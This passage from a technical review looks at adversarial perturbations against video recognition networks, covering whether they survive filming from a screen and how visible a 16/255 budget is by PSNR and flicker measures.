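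All these results are digital. If someone films an attacked video from a screen, the perturbation also has to survive the display, the lens, and a camera whose pixels and frame times do not match the original. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) avoids part of this problem by changing the colour of each whole frame uniformly, somewhat as a change in lighting would, which leaves no fine pattern for the camera to blur. I2V's perturbations do have a fine pattern, so the success of the flickering attack is little evidence that they would survive filming.

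### How visible is a budget of 16?

A limit of 8 out of 255 is common in research on image robustness, and image-surrogate attacks on video usually allow twice that. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the size of a change in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r},$$

where $r$ is the root-mean-square change to the pixel values. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 16 has a PSNR of 24 dB, and one that moves every value by 8 has a PSNR of 30. Higher values mean a smaller change. Tang and colleagues report 28.6 to 30.2 dB and call their perturbation barely perceptible. The VCR-Bench attacks averaged 42 to 46 dB, depending on the model, so their high scores on perceptual measures say little about I2V at 16.

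PSNR also ignores how the perturbation changes over time. A fixed pattern of ±16 and one that reverses its sign at every frame both have a PSNR of 24 dB, but in a still scene the first adds no change between frames, while the second changes every pixel value by 32. At 25 frames per second, the second pattern flickers 12.5 times a second. Viewers easily notice flicker at around this rate when a large area brightens and darkens together, though a fine pattern may partly blend into grey. A fixed pattern is noticeable when the scene moves, because it stays in place like dirt on the screen.

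Some studies do measure changes over time. Tang and colleagues' repeated pattern had a lower flicker score than four rival attacks in all six combinations of target and dataset. Gao and colleagues score their videos for flicker and smoothness of motion, among other measures, and report that their attack was among the best two on each. But their surrogates were video networks, and computed scores are no substitute for viewers' judgement. None of these studies appears to include a test in which people watch I2V or BTC-UAP videos at normal speed, which would be the most direct way to find out whether a perturbation with a budget of 16 goes unnoticed.
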